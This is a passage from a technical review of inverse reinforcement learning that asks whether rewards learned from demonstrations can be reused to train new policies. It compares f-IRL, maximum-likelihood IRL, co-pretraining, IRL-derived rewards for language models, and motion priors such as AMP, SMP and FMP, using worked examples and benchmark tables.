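| 3 | 81.0% | −1.0 points | 1.39 | −0.06 |

After the learner overshoots in round 2, the refitted discriminator ranks B above A, but the summed reward shrinks only slightly. A new policy trained on the summed reward after round 3 would choose A 80% of the time, compared with 48% for one trained on the discriminator's reward.

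The loss function explains much of this difference. For an ordinary discriminator with logit ℓ(x), the derivative of its objective is

p_E(x) · (1 − D(x)) − p_L(x) · D(x).

When the learner matches the expert, the derivative of the discriminator's objective is zero only if D(x) is ½, so any further training flattens the reward. The game's payoff is linear in the reward, and its derivative with respect to r(x) is p_E(x) − p_L(x), the expert's density minus the learner's. This is zero at the match whatever the reward is, so a reward trained on this payoff can stay unchanged once the learner matches the expert. IRL++ also uses a linear payoff, but adds a penalty on large rewards.

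Summing the gaps can also preserve penalties on states that the learner has stopped visiting. Suppose the walking robot's reward has a separate weight for each state. In the earlier example, the early learner spent 85% of its time on the ground and the expert spent none, so that round lowers the ground's weight by 0.85 times the step size. Later learners that never lie down leave the weight unchanged, so the penalty remains for a new policy to learn from. If the reward is a neural network instead, later updates can erase the penalty.

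### When the learner lags behind

The gap reliably indicates an error in the reward only if the learner has finished training on that reward. Suppose w has already reached its correct value of 1.39, but the learner still chooses A half the time because its training is unfinished. The gap is 30 points, so the next update raises w to 3.19, even though w was already correct. A policy fully trained on the new reward would choose A 96% of the time.

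Fully training the policy at each step prevents the reward from depending on the learner's current policy, but it takes a lot of compute. Changing the reward slowly enough for the learner to keep up takes less. Both f-IRL and maximum-likelihood IRL rely on some version of this slower updating in practice.

### How f-IRL updates its reward

The f-IRL method of Ni and colleagues uses a discriminator but doesn't use its output as the reward. The discriminator estimates how often the expert visits a state relative to the learner, and this estimate determines how to change a separate reward network. The algorithm repeats three steps:

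1. Train the policy on the current reward with an entropy bonus, and collect its trajectories.
2. Train a discriminator to separate the expert's states from the policy's, and convert its output to the ratio u(s) = p_E(s)/p_L(s).
3. Move the reward network's parameters one step down the gradient of the chosen divergence between the two state distributions.

For trajectories of T steps and an entropy bonus of weight α, the gradient in the last step is

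(1/αT) · Cov( Σₜ h(u(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) ),

where the covariance is over the policy's own trajectories and h depends on the divergence. For the forward KL divergence, the one that averages over the expert's states, h(u) = −u. The update then raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more than the learner does. When the distributions match, u is 1 everywhere, the first sum is the same for every trajectory, and the covariance is zero. The update stops but the reward stays, just as it does in maximum entropy IRL. In the two-action example the two methods are in fact the same, because the covariance reduces to the learner's share of A minus the expert's.

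The formula assumes the policy is optimal for the current reward. In their robot benchmarks, Ni and colleagues trained it for only ten episodes between reward updates, starting from the previous policy and keeping the old data. They say this worked well and saved a lot of computation.

They then ran the retraining test with rewards learned from a single expert trajectory. The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's, first for the learner from the original run and then for a policy trained from scratch. The f-IRL figures are averages over three divergences.

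| Robot | Maximum entropy IRL: learner / new policy | f-IRL: learner / new policy | AIRL: learner / new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.01 / not tested |
| Walker | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.00 / not tested |
| Half-cheetah | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 1.02 | 0.19 / −0.03 |
| Ant | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.00 / not tested |

New policies trained on the rewards from f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL did about as well as the original learners. On the ant they did better, perhaps because the original learners had not finished training on the final reward. Maximum entropy IRL's learners also varied enormously on the ant across its three runs. For f-IRL at least, the results show that a reward can pass the test without full training in each round.

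### The comparison with AIRL

The −0.03 is weak evidence about whether good adversarial rewards stop working when the learner is replaced, because AIRL's reward had failed to train even its own learner well. That learner reached only 19% of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and about zero on the other robots, which is why Ni and colleagues tested no other AIRL rewards. They had also reimplemented AIRL with SAC, the algorithm that produced poor rewards in Zhang and colleagues' later comparison.

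Ni and colleagues could have run a fairer test with f-MAX, an adversarial method from Ghasemipour and colleagues that the benchmark included. Its learner reached 94% of the expert's return on the hopper, but Ni and colleagues didn't train a new policy on its reward because they classed it as a method that doesn't recover one. Their robot experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that f-IRL gives a reusable reward than that adversarial methods don't. Evidence that adversarial methods don't comes mainly from later work, such as that of Luo and colleagues, whose GAIL learners matched the expert before their rewards failed.

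AIRL looks much better on an altered robot. For the ant with two disabled legs, Ni and colleagues report a score of 130.3 for AIRL, 141.1 for f-IRL, 145.5 for maximum entropy IRL and 315.5 for the true reward. They copied AIRL's score from Fu and colleagues because their own version could not match it, so the optimiser differed and the number of demonstrations may have too. Differences of 11 to 15 points across separate experiments don't establish that f-IRL or maximum entropy IRL is better than AIRL. With up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL reached 232.5 in its best run.

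One smaller experiment compares f-IRL with adversarial methods more directly. The agent always started in one corner of a square room, and the target was to spread its visits uniformly over the room. A reward that produces this spread should be higher in distant places, since they are harder to reach. The final rewards from f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL had this pattern, while those from GAIL and f-MAX had a different one that, according to Ni and colleagues, would not produce a uniform spread. They then used each reward as a shaping term in a task with one distant goal that gave a reward of 1 and two distracting goals that gave 0.1. Without shaping, the agent always ended up at a distracting goal. The f-IRL rewards helped it find the better goal under a wider range of settings. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment tests the rewards as shaping terms, not as complete objectives.

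### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), proved that a method can alternate single updates to the policy and the reward and still find a suitable reward. Their objective is the probability of the expert's actions under the policy that maximizes the learned reward plus an entropy bonus. Its gradient is the usual difference between expert and learner, computed with the reward network's gradients instead of fixed features. If the reward is linear in features, the problem is the dual of maximum entropy IRL, and the two have the same solution.

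Each round improves the policy once, samples one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory, and uses the difference between them to update the reward. The policy has to adapt faster than the reward changes. For a fixed reward, each policy step shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, so the policy can adapt fast enough if the reward steps are small.

Zeng and colleagues bound two quantities averaged over K rounds, using a reward step size proportional to 1/√K. The first is the distance between the learner's log-probabilities and those of the best policy for the current reward, and the second is the squared size of the likelihood gradient. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many rounds.

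This guarantee is also about averages, but it is much more useful than the one in the two-action cycle, where choosing A too often in some rounds cancelled choosing it too rarely in others. Here neither quantity can be negative, so low values can't cancel high ones, and each quantity can exceed ten times its average in at most a tenth of the rounds. A reward taken from a random round is therefore likely to be nearly stationary and to have a learner that is close to optimal for it, though the last round could still be an exception. For a linear reward, a small gradient means that the likelihood is close to its maximum, but for a neural network it may also mean that training has stalled at a poor reward.

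The transfer results are encouraging but limited. Zeng and colleagues learned state-only rewards from one trajectory of the healthy ant and used them to train new policies on the disabled one. Their reward scored 187.7, compared with 156.5 for f-IRL and 320.2 for the true reward. The AIRL score is again 130.3, exactly the figure Fu and colleagues published, so it probably isn't from a new run. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their ordinary imitation results because it performed poorly even after a lot of tuning. They didn't report a retraining test in the original environment, which would have shown more directly whether the single-step method makes the reward less reusable.

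### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

Full training takes less computation if the policy starts out close to the expert. Behavioural cloning can supply such a policy, but researchers have repeatedly found that it gets worse soon after adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward, which still starts at random. Their bound on the learner's shortfall includes a term for how much the expert's lead over the initial policy differs between the true and initial rewards, and cloning the policy does not reduce that term.

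The proposed solution uses the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the initial reward, so one round of cloning supplies both the policy and the reward. As in the analysis of AIRL, the logarithm of the expert's policy would be a shaped version of the true reward. Shaping doesn't change the difference between two policies' returns, so this reward can guide the learner correctly even if its values differ from the true reward's.

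Xu and colleagues prove that the initial reward's contribution to the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/(KN), for K rounds and N demonstrations. The bound also contains a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the expert does. If the cloned policy sometimes makes a robot fall and the expert never does, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. In experiments on eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier ones, and on four of them it came close to the expert's performance with far less interaction. Pretraining the policy alone was hardly better than no pretraining.

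This method improves the start of training, but there is little reason to expect the final reward to be more reusable. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues analyse, each round replaces the reward with the one that best separates the expert from the latest policy, within a range of 0 to 1, so the first update discards the pretrained reward. In the two-action example, the new reward is 1 for A and 0 for B while the learner uses A too little, and the reverse once it uses A too much. The initial reward may be the better one to save, at least for policies that stay near the expert's states, where cloning is accurate. The experiments didn't test the initial or the final reward on a new policy.

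### Language models

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial whose lead author also led the maximum-likelihood work, apply the same objective to language models. The student maximises a learned reward minus a KL penalty of weight β towards a fixed reference model, and the reward should make the teacher's answers as probable as possible for that student. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the ideal reward is

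r(x, y) = β · ln [p_teacher(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) again depends only on the prompt. The current student doesn't appear in this formula. Anyone with the same reference model and the same β could reuse the reward.

The linear gap between the rewards of the teacher's and the student's answers can grow without limit, so for the practical algorithm the tutorial suggests a logistic loss on pairs of answers instead. Ma and colleagues analysed this kind of loss, and its ideal reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the *current* student's. If β = 1 and the student starts as a copy of the reference, the two ideal rewards are the same in the first round but differ in later rounds.

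Suppose the reference chooses A 50% of the time and the teacher 80%. The first reward favours A by 1.39, and a student fully trained on it reaches 80%. Refitting the discriminator to this student gives every choice the same reward, so the KL penalty pulls the next fully trained student back to 50%. Here fully training both the reward and the policy causes the instability. Real runs probably avoid this because neither reaches its optimum.

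The tutorial's experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Over two rounds, the model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 and then to 6.60. SPIN, a related method without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. Zeng and colleagues also report that the learned reward model ranked answers better than the log-probability rewards implied by the starting model and by SPIN.

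Another experiment in the tutorial used a reward model trained on both demonstrations and human-style preference data. It ranked 72.6% of answer pairs correctly on RewardBench, a test for reward models, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on preferences alone. All of the net gain came from reasoning questions. The rejected answers paired with the demonstrations all came from the starting model, so this reward model was not trained on answers from a changing student.

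## Can the reward be learned before there is a learner?

If training alongside a learner distorts the reward, one remedy is to fit the reward to the demonstrations alone and freeze it before training any policies. Recent work on animated characters and humanoid robots does this, and the resulting rewards train new policies about as well as adversarial training does. But these rewards measure how closely behaviour resembles the demonstrations, and resembling them can differ from achieving what the expert was trying to achieve.

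### Adversarial motion priors and NEAR

A *motion prior* is a reward for moving naturally. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors for characters in physics simulations. An animator writes a simple task reward, such as one for reaching a target, and a discriminator supplies a second reward for moving in the style of recorded motions. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the two. Because the discriminator trains jointly with the policy, each new task requires training a new discriminator and keeping the recordings to train it on.

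The method in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* learns its reward before any policy exists. It adds random noise of standard deviation σ to a recorded movement x, which gives a noisy movement x′, and fits a function e whose slope at x′ points back to the original:

∇e(x′) ≈ (x − x′)/σ².

Many originals could have produced the same x′, so the best fit is the average direction. This average equals the slope of ln p_σ(x′), where p_σ is the expert's distribution blurred by the noise. The ideal reward is therefore ln p_σ(x) plus a constant. It is a blurred version of ln p_E, the reward Dai and colleagues derived, and it doesn't depend on the learner's distribution.

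Heavy noise also spreads the recordings of walking out enough to give the network training examples far from any of them, such as a robot on the ground. Light noise preserves more detail, so NEAR learns the function at several noise levels. Each policy starts on the version learned with the heaviest noise, moves to lighter-noise versions as its return rises, and moves back if its return falls. NEAR also rescales the reward using the learner's recent returns.

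The reward for a given movement can therefore still change during training. But the energy functions that a user would save contain no information about any learner, and the schedule restarts with each new policy. Switching noise levels may not be necessary for simple movements. The error in the character's pose was 0.49 for walking and 0.62 for running with a fixed noise level, compared with 0.51 and 0.62 with switching. On a martial-arts pose called the crane, the error was 1.38 with fixed noise and 0.94 with switching, although the fixed-noise runs varied widely.

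NEAR's results against AMP were mixed. Their pose errors were equal for walking and nearly equal for running. AMP did better on a punch and the crane pose, and its lead was clearest on the two movements with only one recording each, a mummy-style walk (pose errors of 0.41 for AMP and 0.66 for NEAR) and a spin kick (0.58 and 0.78). NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four of the six movements. *NEAR* attributes AMP's advantage with single recordings to its use of a discriminator, because classifying movements is easier than modelling the whole distribution of the expert's movements.

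### A frozen diffusion model

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They train it to predict the noise that has been added to ten-frame clips of motion, then freeze it. To score a clip from the learner, the algorithm adds known noise εᵢ at three strengths and asks the model for its prediction ε̂ᵢ. The reward is

r = exp( −(w/3) · Σᵢ ‖ε̂ᵢ − εᵢ‖² / μᵢ ),

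where w sets how sharply the reward falls as the errors grow. The model predicts the noise accurately when the underlying clip resembles its training data, so natural clips earn a reward close to 1.

Each μᵢ is a running average of the error at one noise strength, calculated while the policy trains, so the reward again depends partly on the learner. If w is 1 and a clip's errors equal the current averages, the clip earns 0.37. If the learner then improves until the averages halve, the same clip earns 0.14. As with NEAR's schedule, this doesn't change the saved model. Without the scaling, the average position error on a backflip rose from 7 cm to 28 cm.

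The noise strengths also affect which behaviour earns the higher reward. Predicting the noise accurately is equivalent to estimating the original clip accurately, and an ideal model's estimate is the average of all the recordings that could have produced the noisy clip. Suppose an expert holds an arm at either −1 or +1, equally often. If the clip contributes only 10% of the variance in the expert's noisy recordings, the expected squared error is about 0.90 for the expert's positions and 0.09 for an arm at 0, so the reward is higher at a position the expert never uses. If the clip contributes 90%, the error is below 0.01 for the expert's positions and about 0.75 for an arm at 0, so the reward is higher at the expert's positions.

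Mu and colleagues therefore chose moderate noise, at steps 8, 15 and 22 of a 50-step scale. Using steps 29, 36 and 43 instead raised the error on a cartwheel from 4 cm to 17 cm, though it slightly lowered the error on a run and a backflip.

One experiment compared SMP with AMP and with a frozen AMP discriminator, which was used to train new policies on the same task it had been trained on. Task returns in the table range from 0 to 1.

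| Test | AMP | AMP, frozen | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct style, averaged over 12 styles | 96.2% | 20.5% | 96.2% |
| Return, steering | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Return, reaching a target | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Return, dodging a ball | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Return, matching a speed | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Position error, averaged over six single clips | 4.6 cm | 24.6 cm | 4.6 cm |

The frozen-discriminator column shows the results of a retraining test, which the discriminators mostly failed, as they did in the earlier experiments. SMP passed, using one model for all 12 styles and another for steering, reaching and dodging. It also learned well from single clips, so learning the reward first doesn't necessarily cause the weakness NEAR showed on such clips.

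AMP still did better on some measures. It produced a skipping style 98.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for SMP, and was more accurate on the spin kick and the backflip. It also trained faster in one comparison, in 6.2 hours rather than 11.5, partly because SMP used a larger network that covered 100 styles.

SMP also makes retraining easier by starting episodes from poses that the diffusion model generates. A new policy therefore begins near natural movement instead of having to find it from an arbitrary pose. This is a sensible use of the model, but it means the results don't test the reward alone.

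### A reference from flow matching

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns a path from random noise to realistic data. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, use a frozen flow-matching model to turn the learner's latest movement into a more natural version, which then serves as a target. At each moment, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It blends the last ten frames of movement, x, with noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τx, where τ is between 0 and 1.
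2. It follows the model's path from this blend back to a realistic movement, x̂, usually in four small steps.
3. It gives the reward exp(−κe/m), where e is the mean squared difference between x̂ and x, κ sets the sharpness, and m is a scale.

The scale m is the learner's average error early in training. Cheng and colleagues freeze it after about 500 of 30,000 iterations, so the reward function is fixed from then on, apart from the random noise drawn for each episode.

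SMP's estimate can blend several recordings, whereas following the path in small steps produces a single movement. Engineers can inspect this movement or reward only part of it. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded only the legs in a walking task, the legs stayed close to the recorded style while the arms drifted far from it.

They also compared the three methods on a simulated humanoid robot, using the Fréchet distance between the policy's movements and held-out recordings. This distance compares the averages and spread of two sets of data. A score of 1 means the policy's movements differ from the recordings about as much as the recordings differ from each other.

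| Reward for style | Reaching a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| AMP, frozen discriminator from the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP | 5.84 | 4.11 |
| FMP | 5.42 | 4.04 |

All the policies completed the tasks about equally well, but AMP stayed closest to the recordings on both tasks, provided that its discriminator kept training. This is probably partly because a discriminator can detect any remaining difference between the current learner and the expert, including a lack of variety, while a fixed prior scores each clip regardless of what else the learner does. AMP's low steering score in Mu and colleagues' comparison may therefore come from their set-up rather than a general weakness.

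### Rewards from fine-tuned language models

For language models, a reward can come directly from supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary training on a teacher's answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that this training is equivalent to a form of IRL. If π_SFT is the fine-tuned model, s the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added, then

ln π_SFT(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

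As in the analysis of AIRL, the log-probability is thus a reward plus a shaping term.

In practice, this reward worked badly. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token costs something, and a model can raise its total by writing less. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline:

r̂(s, a) = ln π_SFT(a | s) − ln π_half(a | s),

where π_half is a checkpoint of the same model from halfway through fine-tuning. They then trained the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning on r̂. For four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a judge preferred the new answers to the fine-tuned model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of prompts. Without the baseline, the figures were 40% to 51%, and only one of the 12 was above half.

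The baseline makes the reward depend on a particular earlier model, but not on the current learner. Both checkpoints are frozen, so the reward for a token in a given context never changes. However, the reward reflects the change between the checkpoints. In the two-action example, suppose the fine-tuned model gives A a probability of 80%, matching the teacher, and the halfway checkpoint gave it 70%. The reward is +0.13 for A and −0.41 for B. If the halfway checkpoint had overshot to 85%, the reward would be −0.06 for A and +0.29 for B. The teacher and the final model are the same in both cases, but the ranking of A and B reverses, as it does with a discriminator.

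Li and colleagues' results for different baselines are consistent with this. A checkpoint from around the middle of fine-tuning worked best. They explain that an early checkpoint is too weak a comparison, while a late one is so similar to the final model that the reward shrinks towards zero.

The shaping argument doesn't justify the baseline either. If both checkpoints implied the same reward up to shaping, subtracting one reward from the other would leave only a shaping term, which doesn't favor any answer. Any useful signal must therefore come from a difference between the implied rewards. Training on that difference pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning moved it. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the fine-tuned model, the best policy in the 70% case chooses A 87% of the time, past the teacher's 80%. This may improve answers if fine-tuning stopped too early, but it isn't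 imitation of the teacher.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, and take this as a reason to trust rewards recovered from a good policy. This is a weaker reason than it seems, because the theorem measures error from the reward at the solution, where the proof assumes that learner and expert match. In the proof, the reward at the solution is whichever one minimises the regulariser, a penalty that doesn't depend on the demonstrations. If the regulariser penalises the size of the reward, the reward at the solution is zero everywhere.

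The experiments are better evidence that the reward is useful, but they don't show that it can be reused, because every policy started from the fine-tuned model that supplied the reward.

### Typical behaviour and the expert's aim

Even when a motion prior is learned without the learner, it measures how *typical* a movement is of the recordings, which can differ from what the expert wants even with unlimited data. In the walking example, suppose the reward for each step is ln p_E(s, a), which equals ln π_E(a | s) + ln p_E(s). The first term alone is enough to reproduce the expert when the policy has an entropy bonus of weight 1. The second term rewards the robot for being in common states. It adds −0.11 at each striding step and −2.30 at each shuffling step, because the expert shuffles only 10% of the time.

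A new policy trained to convergence on this reward would shuffle about 0.06% of the time. It would almost never slow down to set off or turn, although the expert does so whenever it needs to. The reward that Dai and colleagues derived does not have this problem when a sample is a single object, but adding up the typicality of many short clips gives common states too much weight. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that SMP policies tend to settle on a few skills instead of the full range, especially with large datasets.

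The recordings also don't show why a behaviour is absent. An expert may never step off a ledge because they are avoiding it, and never climb a ladder because they didn't need to. Adding noise lets the model rate these missing behaviours, but the rating depends on how much they resemble recorded movements, not on their consequences. For example, a tennis swing can look almost perfectly natural and still miss the ball by a few centimetres.

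The usual reply is that a motion prior is meant to represent only part of the objective. Peng and colleagues specified the goal with a separate task reward, and Mu and colleagues do the same. This split, which resembles the one Glazer and colleagues used, can work even when the recordings lack the necessary skill. In the ball-dodging task, SMP's recordings contained only running, but the policy learned to jump and dodge. Its return was 0.73, compared with 0.28 for a policy with no prior. AMP may have done badly because its discriminator could identify any jump as the learner's and penalise it heavily.

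This division of labour works less well when the task reward is sparse. In Cheng and colleagues' tennis task, the reward for hitting the ball is nonzero only within about 0.1 seconds of contact, so the prior has to guide the approach and the backswing. But a general tennis prior has no information about where the ball is. The next table shows how often policies struck the ball when the prior did and didn't receive this information.

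| Prior | Balls struck, no context | Balls struck, with context | Distance from recordings, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 3% | 59% | 5.6 |
| SMP | 2% | 80% | 17.9 |
| FMP | 7% | 81% | 14.5 |

A policy with no prior struck 8% of the balls, so a prior without context didn't help. With context, the fixed priors struck more balls than AMP, though AMP again stayed closer to the recordings. In a box-carrying task, where the task reward gave more guidance, context raised FMP's success from 55% to 83%.

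The context consists of the point of contact, the direction in which the ball should leave and the time remaining. For the recordings, Cheng and colleagues worked these out from the moment of contact in each stroke. The prior then measures how typical a movement is of an expert about to hit that ball in that way. This is much closer to the expert's aim, but the designers supplied the aim by choosing what to condition on, rather than having the model infer it.

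Context doesn't fully prevent a policy from settling on one habit either. FMP's target is a corrected version of what the policy is already doing, so a policy that plays a forehand when it should play a backhand may be guided towards a better forehand. Cheng and colleagues measured the imbalance between the two strokes on a scale from 0 (equally good) to 1 (only one stroke learned). It was 0.24 when τ was 0.2, a setting that hides most of the original movement, and 0.73 when τ was 0.8. The reward function is fixed in both cases, so the reward isn't policy-dependent. The policy can still favour one stroke because a fixed function can have several peaks, and a policy tends to climb the nearest one.

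### Learning which demonstrations are relevant

In *FMP*, the designers decide what context the prior receives and label the recordings with it. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, try to learn the connection between context and movement instead. They argue that "motion plausibility and task relevance are not equivalent", since walking suits a nearby target and running a distant one. Their method, CMP, learns a score R(c, x) for how well a recorded movement x suits a context c, and weights the recordings by

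w(c, x) = exp(αR(c, x)) / average of exp(αR(c, x′)) over all recordings x′,

where α controls how selective the weights are. Suppose 90% of the recordings are walking and 10% are running, and that for a distant target R is −0.5 for walking and +0.5 for running. If α is 3, running's effective share rises from 10% to 69%.

CMP uses these weights to train an adapter, a small add-on network that adjusts the original prior's output for each context. The original prior can be an AMP discriminator, which keeps training, or SMP's frozen diffusion model. Mo and colleagues tested both on five tasks, including steering, dodging and dribbling a ball. CMP improved the final return on all five with either prior, though the gains were generally smaller with SMP. It also continued to perform well when they made the mix of recordings severely unbalanced, which addresses part of the problem with rewarding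 whatever is common.

However, CMP lets the learner influence the reward again. It trains the score R on the current policy's attempts, treating movements that turned out better than expected as suitable for their context. Another part of the training objective favours recorded movements over the policy's, which keeps the scores tied to the demonstrations. But if an early policy reaches distant targets by walking, CMP may learn that walking suits distant targets. The frozen diffusion model remains reusable, but the adapter reflects one learner's experience. Training a new adapter for each policy would avoid inheriting those preferences, but CMP trains adapters on the reference motions, so the user would have to keep the recordings that SMP had made unnecessary.
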